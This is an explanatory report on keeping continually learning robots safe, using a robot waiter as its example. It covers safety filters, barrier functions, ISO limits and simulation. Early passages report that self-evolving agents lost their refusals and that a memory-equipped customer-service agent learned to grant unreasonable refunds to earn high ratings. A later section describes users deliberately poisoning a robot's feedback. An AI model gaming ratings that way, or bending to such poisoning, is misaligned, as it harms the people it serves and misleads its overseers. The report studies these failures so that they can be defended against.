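| Model | Trained on tasks they had generated themselves | Every model tested became less safe |
| Memory | Stored strategies from three rounds of coding work | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Wrote a tool for a harmless job, then reused it where it could cause harm | On average, 65.5% of cases were unsafe |
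| Workflow | Revised the steps over 20 rounds to solve more coding problems | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

A new, seemingly harmless workflow generated three answers and combined them, but this favoured the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It trained a model to give helpful answers to harmless requests that contained alarming words. The model learned to suppress its refusals in general, and then complied with harmful requests too.

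The decline could be gradual or sudden. When Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps during 200 steps of self-training, safety fell gradually. In a separate test of 100 simulated rounds, a customer-service agent with a memory stayed stable until its safety collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Shao and colleagues measured the collapse with only ten test questions, so its size is uncertain, but its cause is fairly clear from the logs.

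Researchers gave seven language models handwritten memories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. The models chose an unsafe action in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the memories. This shows how readily the models follow a misleading history, but not how often such a history would arise on its own. Telling them to treat memories as references, not rules, only reduced the figure to 51.4%.

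Much of the mechanism also applies to robots. Nguyen and colleagues match the model and memory pathways to a robot's policy, perception and stored experience, and the workflow pathway to its planning. A robot waiter that remembers its customers could also turn one lucky event into a rule. If a child reaches out to touch the robot while it is moving and the parents laugh, it might start driving up to children.

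The percentages do not carry over to robots, because most of them measure responses to harmful written requests, and a robot waiter that receives no such requests cannot become less likely to refuse them. The results on tools matter only for robots that write their own software. A robot also gathers experience more slowly than a software agent, which gives people more time to notice a change, but a burn caused by a robot is harder to reverse than a refund issued by a software agent.

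*HazardArena* (2026) offers related evidence from a physical arm that follows instructions. The arm practised only safe tasks and was then given hazardous versions of them. It completed 39.6% of the hazardous versions and 46.0% of the safe ones. Adding examples of refusal to its training cut hazardous completions to 0.4% without reducing its success on safe tasks. Learning safe tasks did not teach the arm to refuse dangerous ones, though the experiment doesn't show that training removed any earlier tendency to refuse.

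### Drifting towards the most frequent customers

Our waiter keeps a separate distance for each regular, but it needs a shared starting distance for newcomers. Suppose every customer reaction moves this shared distance by 2 centimetres. Twenty office workers, who like the waiter to stop at 60 centimetres, come in five times a week. Eighty other people, who prefer 90, come in once. Each week, people who want the waiter closer make 100 visits and people who want it further away make 80, so the shared distance drifts to about 60 centimetres, although four in five customers want 90. The distance would drift in a similar way if everyone visited equally often but one group complained more.

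The harm can then reinforce itself, because customers who dislike the new distance may stop coming, and the waiter no longer receives their reactions. The average reaction may even improve because they have left. A manager would see the problem only by comparing groups of customers and checking who has stopped visiting.

The evidence from robots comes from simulation. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports that a single shared policy often neglects minority preferences. The paper instead sorts the users of simulated robots into groups with similar preferences and trains one policy for each group. When feedback was sparse and noisy, this worked better than one policy for everyone or one for each person, because members of a group could make up for each other's missing or mistaken feedback. A few group policies are also easier to check than hundreds of personal ones.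 *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) describes a way to detect minority groups in feedback on a simulated robot task, but leaves open how the robot should balance their wishes against everyone else's.

### Deliberate mis-teaching

Some people will teach a robot badly on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. If six teenagers each tell the waiter "closer" five times over lunch, and each request reduces its shared distance by 2 centimetres, that distance will fall from 90 to 30 centimetres even though the robot understood every word and followed its learning rule exactly. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), which describes a language model that learns from conversations with its users, warns that a malicious user could encourage it to give harmful answers.

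A sudden run of identical feedback from a few people is a sign of poisoning, although a party of new customers with unusual tastes would look the same. An attacker can also avoid creating such a run by spreading the feedback out. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies attackers who adapt while a program is learning, including attacks on a reward program that learns from people's ratings of text. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses mathematically how well learning from preferences withstands an attacker. Neither paper tests a robot working among people.

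*Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019) cites research in which people, especially children, were hostile and even abusive towards robots. In the paper's own experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp objects while a person tried to make it fail, and this could make its grip more robust. The person disturbed the grasps but did not grade them, so a failed grasp still counted as a failure. Because the teenagers do control the grades, more of their feedback makes the waiter worse. So far, the evidence for this kind of attack comes from software and theory rather than from physical robots in use.

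### An outdated model of the robot's own body

A robot also needs to know how its own body moves. A robot waiter travelling at 0.8 metres per second that brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared needs 20 centimetres to stop. If its brakes wear until they are half as strong, it needs 40. Software that still uses the old stopping distance will start braking too late.

Learning from customers can hide a mechanical fault such as worn brakes. A robot waiter with worn brakes stops 20 centimetres too close to customers, who lean back. Updates then increase its estimates of the distances they prefer until it stops in the right place again, and everyone seems satisfied. But the updates have corrected only its approach to tables, so it still overshoots by 20 centimetres when a child runs out in front of it. Once a mechanic replaces the brakes, it stops too far from every customer.

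Nguyen and colleagues call such body drift a fifth misevolution pathway, which the software study did not cover because software has no body. They point out that an outdated body model can also undermine other safeguards. If engineers test an update in a simulator that still models good brakes after the real ones have worn, the robot waiter may pass the test but hit someone in the restaurant.

The best evidence on how continued learning copes with a changing body comes from simulation. In another experiment, Coursey and colleagues removed and later restored the legs of a simulated running robot. Its reward fell after each change, including the repairs. These changes were sudden and the learning program was notified of them, whereas a physical robot's brakes wear gradually and without notice. Brake wear shows up as a growing gap between where the software predicts the robot will stop and where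 its sensors show it stopped.

### Habits that people still rely on

People learn a robot's habits and plan around them, so an update that changes those habits can endanger the people who know the robot best. Suppose a robot waiter has never reversed out of an aisle, so the kitchen staff have learned to walk close behind it with full trays. An update then teaches it to reverse when the way ahead is blocked. Deliveries get faster, and the new policy causes no trouble in tests with strangers, who keep their distance. But the robot may back into the kitchen staff, who still expect it not to reverse.

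In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect in an online game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an automated assistant named Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice would also earn nothing on average. To earn money, players had to learn where Marvin made mistakes, such as on blue squares.

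After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players received an update that made Marvin, the assistant, right 85% of the time. Teams did better when the update only removed errors. When it introduced errors in new places, teams did worse than those whose assistant had not changed, because players kept trusting Marvin where it was no longer reliable. Their results stabilised once they learned where Marvin now made errors.

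Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

If the old waiter handled 90 out of 100 situations well and the new one handles 92, the score can still be below 1. The new waiter might succeed in 85 of the original 90 and in seven of the other ten. C is then 85/90, or about 0.94, and people expect good behaviour in five situations where they no longer get it. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tests, on predicting hospital deaths, a more accurate program scored only 0.40. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility and, up to a point, reduced accuracy only slightly. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the penalty to account for each user's expectations. On average, the effects of its eight variants ranged from worsening the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility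 by 6.4% to improving it by 10.2%.

All of this evidence comes from software that gives advice. If the same problem occurred on a physical robot, experienced staff and regular customers would have more near misses after an update, while newcomers would not. The danger may also last longer than in the game, where players had 75 rounds to learn the new pattern. If the robot waiter changes its policy after every table, the staff may never have time to learn one pattern before the next replaces it.

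People also adapt to the new robot, and this can make several of its safeguards unreliable at once. If the staff start leaving more room behind the waiter, its recordings of how people move go out of date, and so do any safety margins engineers calculated from them. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* points out that combining methods gives less protection than it seems to when they all depend on people behaving as they did before. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, also warns that a robot that blindly trusts a learned model of people may confidently plan something unsafe. The waiter might reverse without slowing because the staff behind it stepped aside in all its recordings.

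## Setting limits that learning cannot change

Training can weaken any ability stored in a robot's neural network, including the braking that protects a child. Designers can protect a safeguard from training by building it into separate code or hardware. The robot then keeps learning within limits that training cannot change. The designers first have to decide which parts of the robot may learn.

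### Choosing which parts may learn

The simplest division is a short list of permitted actions. Designers write and test each action in advance, and the robot learns only when or where to use it. Nguyen and Kemp (2012) tried this with a two-armed robot on wheels in *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed*. A user pointed a laser at a light switch or a drawer and selected a pair of behaviours to use there, such as switching the light on and off. The robot then practised alone, trying points a few centimetres around the laser spot and learning from camera images which ones worked. Practice could change where the robot used a behaviour but could not add a new movement. The robot needed fewer than 150 practice attempts for each of six devices, and in 110 later trials it always succeeded by the second attempt.

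A robot waiter could similarly have five permitted stopping distances, from 70 to 110 centimetres. The six teenagers who could get an unrestricted robot to stop at 30 centimetres instead of 90 would then get it no closer than 70. If the list of permitted actions leaves out touching shoulders and topping up wine, the robot cannot learn to do either, however many smiles it misreads. But a permitted action can still be dangerous at the wrong moment, such as driving to table six when a child steps into the aisle. The list does not help the robot detect the child.

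Designers can also restrict learning to certain areas. The waiter could always follow its original policy behind the kitchen door, so that staff carrying trays never have to deal with a newly learned habit such as reversing. The robot would need to know only roughly where it is. When Nguyen and Kemp sent their robot back to the same spot repeatedly, its position typically varied by about 2 centimetres. That was enough to make it miss a light switch, but would hardly matter at a kitchen door.

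A third option is to freeze the main model and let the robot learn a small correction to its output. Suppose the frozen model brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared for a child, and fixed code stops the correction from changing this by more than 0.3. Even if training makes the correction as harmful as possible, the robot brakes at 1.3. From 0.8 metres per second, it stops in 25 centimetres instead of 20.

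Limiting the size of a learned correction matters more than freezing the safe controller it modifies, because a correction that outweighs the controller can undo its protection. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that adds a learned correction directly to the output of a fixed safe controller. During training in simulation, the method broke the safety limits on average 16 times while balancing a pole on a cart and 1,259 times while flying a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

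Keeping the learnable part small may not prevent forgetting. In a simulation in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022), a robot retrained only the last layer of a network that predicted how a person would move. Its predictions for other encounters still got slightly worse over time, and Pandya and Liu suggest that the network was forgetting its earlier training.

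### Filtering each action

Lists and caps don't respond to what is happening around the robot, so designers often add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action just before the robot carries it out. The filter has a monitor that measures how close the robot is to breaking a limit, a fallback controller that can keep the robot safe, and a rule for when to intervene. The same filter applies to the original policy and to a newly learned one, and it doesn't depend on how either policy works.

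Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive while the robot is within its limit and zero at the edge. For a waiter that must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance to the nearest person. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −kh.

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and k sets how quickly the robot may use up the margin. Since the distance shrinks at the closing speed, the condition limits the closing speed to k(d − 0.5). If k is 1 per second, the limit at 2.0 metres is 1.5 metres per second. If a customer walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot must retreat at no less than 0.1 metres per second to stay within the limit.

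| Distance to customer | Highest closing speed | What the robot must do if the customer approaches at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m/s | Advance at no more than 0.9 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | Retreat at 0.1 m/s or faster |
| 1.3 m | 0.8 m/s | Retreat at 0.8 m/s or faster |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | Retreat at 1.1 m/s or faster |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | Retreat at 1.6 m/s or faster |

If the gap always closes at exactly the permitted speed, it shrinks from 2.0 metres to 1.05 after one second and 0.57 after three, but never reaches 0.5. A robot waiter that can reverse at only 0.8 metres per second cannot comply once a customer walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second is within 1.3 metres. No action available to the robot then satisfies the limit, so the designers must decide in advance what it will do instead.

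They also have to match k to the brakes. If k is 1, a waiter approaching a seated customer at 0.8 metres per second reaches the speed limit 1.3 metres away and must then slow down at k × 0.8, or 0.8 metres per second squared. New brakes can manage 1.6, and brakes worn to half their strength can only just manage 0.8. If k were 3, the waiter could keep its speed until it was 77 centimetres away, but would then have to brake at 2.4, which even new brakes cannot do.

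When the policy's action breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it:

choose a to minimise ½‖a − a_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −kh.

Each additional person adds another condition, and the conditions can conflict. Suppose the customer at 2.0 metres is still approaching at 1.6 metres per second while a member of staff stands 0.55 metres behind the robot. The robot must retreat at 0.1 metres per second to satisfy the first condition, but the second limits its retreat to 0.05 metres per second.

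### Safe sets that change with the robot

A barrier condition checks how fast the margin is shrinking now. Another kind of filter works out whether the robot could still avoid trouble later. Let l(x) measure how far the robot is from a danger zone when it is in state x, which includes its position and speed. The safety value of that state is

V(x) = max over possible controls of [min over future times of l(xₜ)].

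V(x) is the closest the robot would come to danger if it did its best from now on to stay away. The reachable safe set contains all the states for which this distance is acceptable. The policy may do anything inside the set, and the fallback controller takes over at the edge.

The safe set is only as accurate as the robot's model of its own body, and computing it exactly is slow. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) cites a calculation that took three days for a system described by four numbers. The paper's method approximates the set and keeps updating it. It first trains a fallback controller in simulation to avoid obstacles with many versions of the robot's body. While the robot works, a program simulates that controller for each version that fits the measurements so far and bases the set on the worst result.

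Suppose the waiter's brakes could be anywhere between new and half worn. At 0.8 metres per second, it needs between 20 and 40 centimetres to stop. With a chair 45 centimetres ahead, the worst case leaves a gap of 5 centimetres. If the designers require at least 10, a limit that learning cannot change, the fallback controller brakes immediately. Once measurements show that the brakes can slow the waiter at a rate of at least 1.4 metres per second squared, the worst-case stopping distance falls to 23 centimetres and the waiter may continue. If the brakes later wear, the estimated deceleration falls and the waiter starts braking earlier.

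Shih and colleagues compared this with a filter that never revised its estimate, running 200 simulated trials for each condition. From random starting positions, the two did about equally well because the robots rarely came close to an obstacle. From difficult positions, a two-jointed arm with an uncertain load avoided the obstacle in 99.5% of trials with updates and 85% without. A three-jointed arm hit the obstacle in most trials either way, avoiding it in only 39.5% with updates and 27.5% without.

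The mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot's true properties are among the versions that the program simulates. A real mass or braking strength can take any value, so the program has to test a sample of values, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds. Each check also took between 0.10 and 0.25 seconds. In 0.25 seconds, a waiter moving at 0.8 metres per second covers 20 centimetres, and a running child covers much more.

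### Offering the policy only safe directions

These filters correct an action after the policy has chosen it. ATACOM, short for Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold, instead converts the policy's output into a movement that respects the limits. Its developers explain the idea with a sphere in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021). A point that always moves along the sphere's surface never leaves it. ATACOM turns the robot's limits into such a surface and uses the policy's output only to choose a direction along it.

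A rule such as "stay at least 0.5 metres away" permits a whole region, not a surface, so the method adds a variable, μ, that represents the unused margin. In the original version, the waiter's limit becomes

(0.5 − d) + ½μ² = 0.

At 2.0 metres, μ is √3, about 1.73. The robot may change d only if μ also changes to keep the equation true. When the program scales the direction in which d and μ change together to length one, a command α from the policy changes the distance at a rate of αμ/√(1 + μ²). A command of 1 metre per second therefore moves the robot at 0.87 metres per second when it is 2.0 metres away, at 0.30 when it has 5 centimetres of margin left, and not at all at the limit.

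The flaw in this version is that μ = −1.73 also satisfies the equation at 2.0 metres, and with that value the same command moves the robot the opposite way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the squared term with one that gives a single value of μ for each distance and hardly changes commands when the robot is far from the limit. It also adds a term that compensates for people's movements, which the robot cannot control.

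Digital controllers move a robot in small steps, and a straight step along a sphere ends slightly above its surface. Robohub notes that small violations of the limits are therefore unavoidable, although a correction term pulls the robot back and faster control makes the violations smaller.

Liu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to deliver a cup of water while a person reached around the same table. The simulated person repeated movements recorded from someone who ignored the robot. The robot had an average of 9.2 collisions over 2 million training steps, which is very few for reinforcement learning but far too many for a restaurant. The researchers then ran the finished policy on a physical robot beside a person who was looking at a phone. The robot had no collisions in 25 trials and delivered the cup without spilling in 96% of them. Twenty-five trials are too few to rule out a collision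 rate of one in ten, and the robot was no longer learning during them.

The method also keeps the robot safe only from one step to the next. Robohub compares the remaining danger to predators surrounding their prey, which can dodge every predator for a while and still end up trapped. Two groups of diners leaving their tables at once could trap a robot waiter in the same way.

### AutoSafe

Filters can also interfere with learning. If a filter holds the waiter to 0.5 metres per second, a policy that outputs 0.9 gets the same result and the same reward as one that outputs 2.0. The training program cannot tell which was the smaller mistake. Abrupt switches to a fallback controller cause further trouble, because the robot's experience suddenly comes from a different controller. AutoSafe, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, blends the two controllers gradually instead:

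a = (1 − λ)a_policy + λa_safe.

The action a_safe comes from a controller that engineers have designed and checked mathematically using a simplified model of the robot. Its weight, λ, rises from 0 well inside the limits to 1 at the edge:

λ = (e^(p(1 − Δ)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

Δ is the remaining safety margin, from 1 (plenty) to 0 (none), and p determines how late the safe controller gains influence. Suppose the waiter's policy outputs 0.6 metres per second, the safe controller outputs a stop, and p is 5. With half the margin left, λ is 0.08 and the waiter moves at 0.55 metres per second. With a fifth left, λ is 0.36 and it moves at 0.38, and with none left it stops. The blend shrinks the policy's random exploration in the same proportion, so the robot experiments less as it nears a limit.

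Training can change the policy and p, but not how the margin is measured, the safe controller, or its complete takeover at the edge. This division is sensible, but training can still make the robot less cautious. When the task pulled the robot away from where the safe controller was steering it, p rose and the safe controller lost influence. Cao and colleagues capped p at 25. At that value, the safe controller would have a weight of less than 1% with a fifth of the margin left, so it would take over almost as abruptly as an ordinary switch.

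In CartPole, one of their simulated tests, a cart had to balance a pole without moving too far or letting the pole tip too much. In another, a quadrotor had to reach a target without leaving a set space. The table gives averages over five runs. Higher scores are better, and the violation figures count all violations during training.

| Method | CartPole score | CartPole violations | Quadrotor score | Quadrotor violations |
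|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without a filter | 478.6 | 74.4 | 0.6 | 2,437.2 |
| Control barrier filter | 448.2 | 43.8 | 132.4 | 876.6 |
| Abrupt switch to the safe controller | 384.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 50.0 |
| Safe controller alone | 304.3 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |

On CartPole, AutoSafe scored almost as well as learning without a filter and never broke a limit. On the quadrotor, the blend achieved far more than either the safe controller or the learner alone. The control barrier filter's result may understate how well it can work, since Cao and colleagues say that it often found no permitted action near the edge and might improve with more tuning.

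The quadrotor's zero violations also depended on an extra safety margin, set at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With no extra margin, AutoSafe averaged one violation and scored only 498.0, so the safe controller's mathematical certificate evidently did not describe the simulated quadrotor perfectly. With the margin set to 1, the safe controller did all the flying and the quadrotor achieved almost nothing.

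Cao and colleagues also trained a physical cart-pole. A small onboard computer made 50 decisions a second while a remote workstation sent it updated policies. In three runs, the cart improved while staying within its limits. This is good evidence that a machine can learn safely when engineers understand its physics well. None of the tests involved people, whose movements are much harder to put into equations.

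### What the ISO standards require

Designers setting limits for a robot waiter have few official numbers to copy. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. The second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), includes most of an earlier specification on robots that share space with workers. It excludes service robots that the public can approach and is written for settings where the people nearby are working adults. Its limits are therefore a useful reference for a robot waiter, but the standard does not cover one.

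The revision created a class for weak robots, Class I. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the limits for this class as 10 kilograms of moving mass, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second, and a maximum force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. A study at the University of Mainz found that 50 newtons was below the onset of pain for every body part tested. The robot must meet these limits through its physical construction, without help from software. This suits a learning robot because no update can make its motors physically stronger. A robot waiter would probably be too heavy to qualify, because a moving base counts towards the mass.

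Stronger robots need safety functions that limit them. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists a mandatory reduced-speed function, also capped at 250 millimetres per second. A robot waiter at that speed would take 40 seconds to cover 10 metres, compared with 12.5 seconds at 0.8 metres per second. The standard also limits force and pressure separately, and the pressure limit matters most for sharp edges. It distinguishes contact that traps part of the body from contact that only pushes it away.

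Ferraro and colleagues say that engineers must work out the separation distance for each robot and its safety functions, and ISO devotes a binding annex to the calculation. A rough example shows why the distance varies. A robot waiter that travels at 0.8 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared needs 0.7 seconds and 36 centimetres to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres. The robot must therefore start reacting while the person is at least 1.48 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor errors. With worn brakes, the figure rises to 2.48 metres.

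The standards also specify how reliable a safety function must be. For robots outside Class I, one option that Ferraro and colleagues describe requires fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per 10 million hours. The makers of a learned policy would have to run it for almost 7 million hours without a failure to show, by testing alone and with 95% confidence, that it was that reliable. They would have to repeat the test after every update. This is a strong reason to keep the emergency stop out of the neural network.

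Even a gentle bump can cause harm that the force limits do not consider, such as tipping a bowl of soup over a child.

### When the sensors or the human model are wrong

A filter protects people only as well as it measures and predicts their movements. In the earlier example, the customer approaches from 2.0 metres away at 1.6 metres per second, so the robot should retreat at 0.1 metres per second to keep their closing speed at the limit of 1.5. If the sensors put her speed at 1.2, the filter instead lets the robot advance at 0.3, and they close at 1.9. If the sensors miss her, the filter applies no limit.

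The experiments largely avoided this problem. Liu and colleagues tracked the person with a motion-capture system and state that their method needs perfect perception. They also measured distances with a neural network that had learned the shape of the human body, so even this fixed limit depended on learning. Freezing that network prevents updates from corrupting it but does not correct its existing errors.

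One reply is to make the limit stricter when the robot is less sure about the person. Pandya and Liu have the robot estimate both how someone will move and how wrong that estimate might be. The filter then allows for errors of up to three standard deviations, which should cover 99.7% of cases. In a simplified version for the waiter, the rule becomes

estimated closing speed + 3σ ≤ k(d − 0.5),

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the person's estimated speed. If a customer is standing 2.0 metres away and σ is 0.3 metres per second, the waiter may approach at 0.6. When it has watched her for longer and σ has fallen to 0.1, it may approach at 1.2.

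The 99.7% holds only if the robot estimates its own uncertainty accurately. A robot that has observed only calm adults may make a badly wrong prediction about a child chasing a balloon, with high confidence. The figure also applies to each step separately. If the filter is active for 20 steps and the errors are independent, there is about a 6% chance that at least one error exceeds the allowance. That need not cause a collision, since the robot still has some distance to spare, but the guarantee over those 20 steps is much weaker than 99.7%.

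A robot can reduce its uncertainty about people by going near them to see how they react. In Pandya and Liu's simulations, a robot that did this learned to predict people's reactions better than one that only pursued its goal, but it triggered its filter 19.7 times in 100 steps, compared with 6.3 for the other robot. A robot that avoided uncertainty moved away from the person and triggered the filter less than once, but learned little about how people would respond to it. The simulated people could not be frightened, but a robot waiter that drove at real customers to study their reactions might scare them away without ever touching them.

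It is better to add protection that doesn't depend on predicting what people will do. Light construction, weak motors, soft edges and covered dishes still protect a child whom the sensors miss. The filter makes collisions less likely, and these measures reduce the harm when one happens.

### Robots that freeze

Stricter limits can leave a robot unable to do its job. If σ is 0.5 metres per second, which is plausible for a restless child, the allowance of 3σ uses up the whole 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 2.0 metres. The waiter is then not allowed to approach the table, even if the child is sitting still. It could spend most of a busy evening standing in the aisle.

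Standing still is not always safe either. Staff may trip over a stationary robot, and a customer can walk into one that is holding hot coffee. If a robot keeps stopping, managers may also switch its filter off.

Updating the limits can help. In one of Shih and colleagues' simulations, a car kept its cautious first estimate of its speed, swerved too early and missed its goal. When it refined the estimate as it drove, it avoided the obstacle and reached the goal. But a car can measure its speed far more easily than a waiter can predict a child. The waiter could instead take another route, wait somewhere out of the way, or call a member of staff to carry the plate the last few metres. Designers can prepare these permitted actions in advance, so the robot doesn't have to discover them by testing its limits.

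### Rude behaviour within the limits

None of these filters detects rudeness. With k at 1, the waiter may drive straight at a seated customer at 0.8 metres per second until it is 1.3 metres away. It may also take her plate while she is still eating, because the formula includes nothing about food. The limits Liu and colleagues enforced were similarly about collisions and joints.

Designers can turn some manners into fixed limits. They can set a lower speed limit near tables than collision safety requires, or forbid frontal approaches when the robot can come from another direction. They can also allow the robot to clear a plate only after it has asked and received a clear yes. A simple list of permitted actions is more useful here than advanced mathematics because it can rule out a rude action without measuring how rude it is.

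Such rules still need sensors that can recognise a yes, and they can become irritating. A regular customer who always pushes her plate away when she has finished may not want to be asked the same question every night. If the designers let the robot learn when it can skip the question, it will sometimes guess wrong, and a distance limit will not stop it from taking the plate.

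## Practising in simulation before meeting people

Fixed limits stop a robot waiter from doing certain things, but they don't teach it to serve well. It has to learn that partly by making mistakes. In a simulator, it can spill soup on a child or clear a half-eaten meal a thousand times without burning or insulting anyone. Gao and colleagues add that real attempts use up equipment and people's time, and that a failure may damage something or stop the robot from continuing.

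Simulated practice is also fast. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to move through crowds. Their simulator runs 100 million steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 116 days of non-stop walking, in 26 hours on one graphics card.

### From an empty scene to a trained policy

Designers first build the scene. For a restaurant, they need the walls, tables and aisles, and a model of the robot's mass, wheels and brakes. The scene doesn't have to look real if the policy doesn't use images. Wang and colleagues reduced the robot's surroundings to a flat map, 20 metres square, that recorded how walkable each 10-centimetre cell was, plus the positions and velocities of up to 20 people. They extracted all this from 44 ordinary walking-tour videos filmed in 29 cities.

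Next, the designers choose a human model, a set of assumptions about how simulated people move and react. Wang and colleagues replayed the movements of the people in the videos, so the simulated people followed the same paths whatever the robot did.

Then the designers set the rewards and penalties. In this simulator, a robot earned 5 for reaching its goal and lost 5 for a collision, which also ended the attempt. At every other step it received

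r = 0.5 × (metres of progress towards the goal) − 0.01,

minus small penalties for reversing and for jerky turns. These numbers put a price on hitting someone. Suppose a robot waiter with this reward is travelling at 0.8 metres per second and has 4 metres to go when a customer steps out. If later rewards lose 1% of their value per step, as they did in this study, driving on is worth about 4.2 if nothing goes wrong and −5 if the robot hits her. Waiting five seconds and then driving on is worth about 2.2. If those are the only choices, waiting pays only when driving on carries more than a 22% chance of a collision. Raising the collision penalty from 5 to 200 lowers that threshold to about 1%.

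Penalising a robot for getting too close to people can make it behave worse. Wang and colleagues gave the robot a penalty of 0.1 for each step it spent within 45 centimetres of a person, with the penalty shrinking to zero at 1.2 metres. Its success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.0%, and it hit pedestrians in 11.5% of attempts, up from 4.4%. It also spent more time within 1.2 metres of people, 0.42 seconds per attempt compared with 0.19.

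The designers also vary the conditions at random, which roboticists call domain randomisation. Akalin and Loutfi explain the idea: a policy that succeeds in many different simulators may be robust enough for the real world. Training looks for the policy π that does best on

average of J(π, ξ), with ξ drawn at random from a chosen range,

where J is the expected total reward and ξ is a set of conditions, such as how strong the brakes are and how fast people walk. A robot waiter that practises only with new brakes can learn to start braking 20 centimetres from an obstacle. If the simulated brakes range from new to half worn, it has to learn to start at 40, or to work out how good its brakes are.

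Training maximises average reward, so rare dangers may have little effect on what a robot learns. Suppose the brakes are worn in 1% of attempts, and braking late lowers the reward by 10 in those attempts but raises it by 0.2 in the rest. Braking late then raises the average reward by 0.098 per attempt (0.198 minus 0.1), so the robot learns to do it. Designers can prevent this by making dangerous conditions far more common in the simulator than in real life.

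*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) placed five people and three obstacles at random so that the robot could not memorise a layout. In tests by Wang and colleagues, seeing many ways in which people walk mattered more than starting from many places. Success fell by only one percentage point when they stopped randomising the robot's starting point, but by almost ten points when they used a quarter of the video, which also led the robot to hit pedestrians about three times as often.

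Finally, the designers decide when the policy may meet people. A robot waiter that avoids a running child thousands of times in simulation has been tested only on simulated children. A test in a second simulator gives some idea of how far to trust the first. After full training, the policy that Wang and colleagues built hit a pedestrian in 3.7% of attempts on videos it had never seen. A version that had trained for longer hit one in 13.8% of attempts in Arena, a separate simulator with different streets and crowds. A restaurant's customers won't come from the training videos either, so the restaurant should expect something closer to the second figure, and a robot with that record isn't ready to serve them.

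### Physics engines

A physics engine uses the equations of mechanics to calculate how objects move and collide. It works well for rigid bodies. For example, it can calculate that a robot waiter whose centre of mass is 60 centimetres above the floor and 20 centimetres behind its front wheels will tip forward if it brakes harder than about 3.3 metres per second squared. Soup, napkins and the glare of evening light are harder to simulate, and the simulation includes people only if designers add them.

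*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) measured how well three simulators of this kind predict what a real robot arm does. It ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 attempts in simulation and 1,115 on the arm, while changing the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. It calculated the correlation, r, between the policies' simulated and real success rates. An r of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and an r of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

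The three simulators had average correlations of 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. Training each policy briefly on ten demonstrations per task from the best simulator raised that simulator's correlation to 0.88. With twenty demonstrations, the policies fitted the simulator so closely that their weaknesses there matched their real weaknesses less well than before any tuning. The simulator that averaged 0.73 scored 0.99 for changes in wording but only 0.24 for visual changes, so it would be a poor guide to how a robot copes when a restaurant dims its lights. Each correlation is based on only five policies, so r has to reach about 0.88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

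Simulators modelled closely on real scenes can do better. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.91 across three tasks. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that simulations built from real scenes ranked policies in much the same order as 20 real attempts per policy did.

A high correlation between simulated and real results helps a maker choose the best of several policies, but it doesn't show that any of them is safe. Suppose three robot waiters complete 90%, 94% and 98% of simulated trips without touching anyone, and 50%, 70% and 90% of real ones. The correlation is 1, yet the best waiter touches someone on one real trip in ten, five times as often as in the simulator.

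### Scripted, recorded and learned pedestrians

The oldest way to add people is to script them. In a social-force model, each simulated person accelerates as if pushed and pulled:

acceleration = (preferred velocity − current velocity) / τ + pushes from people and obstacles.

If someone who prefers to walk at 1.3 metres per second has slowed to 0.8, and τ is half a second, the first term accelerates them at 1 metre per second squared. Scripted people keep their distance and move around each other fairly realistically, but they don't stop to look for a handbag or turn round to wave.

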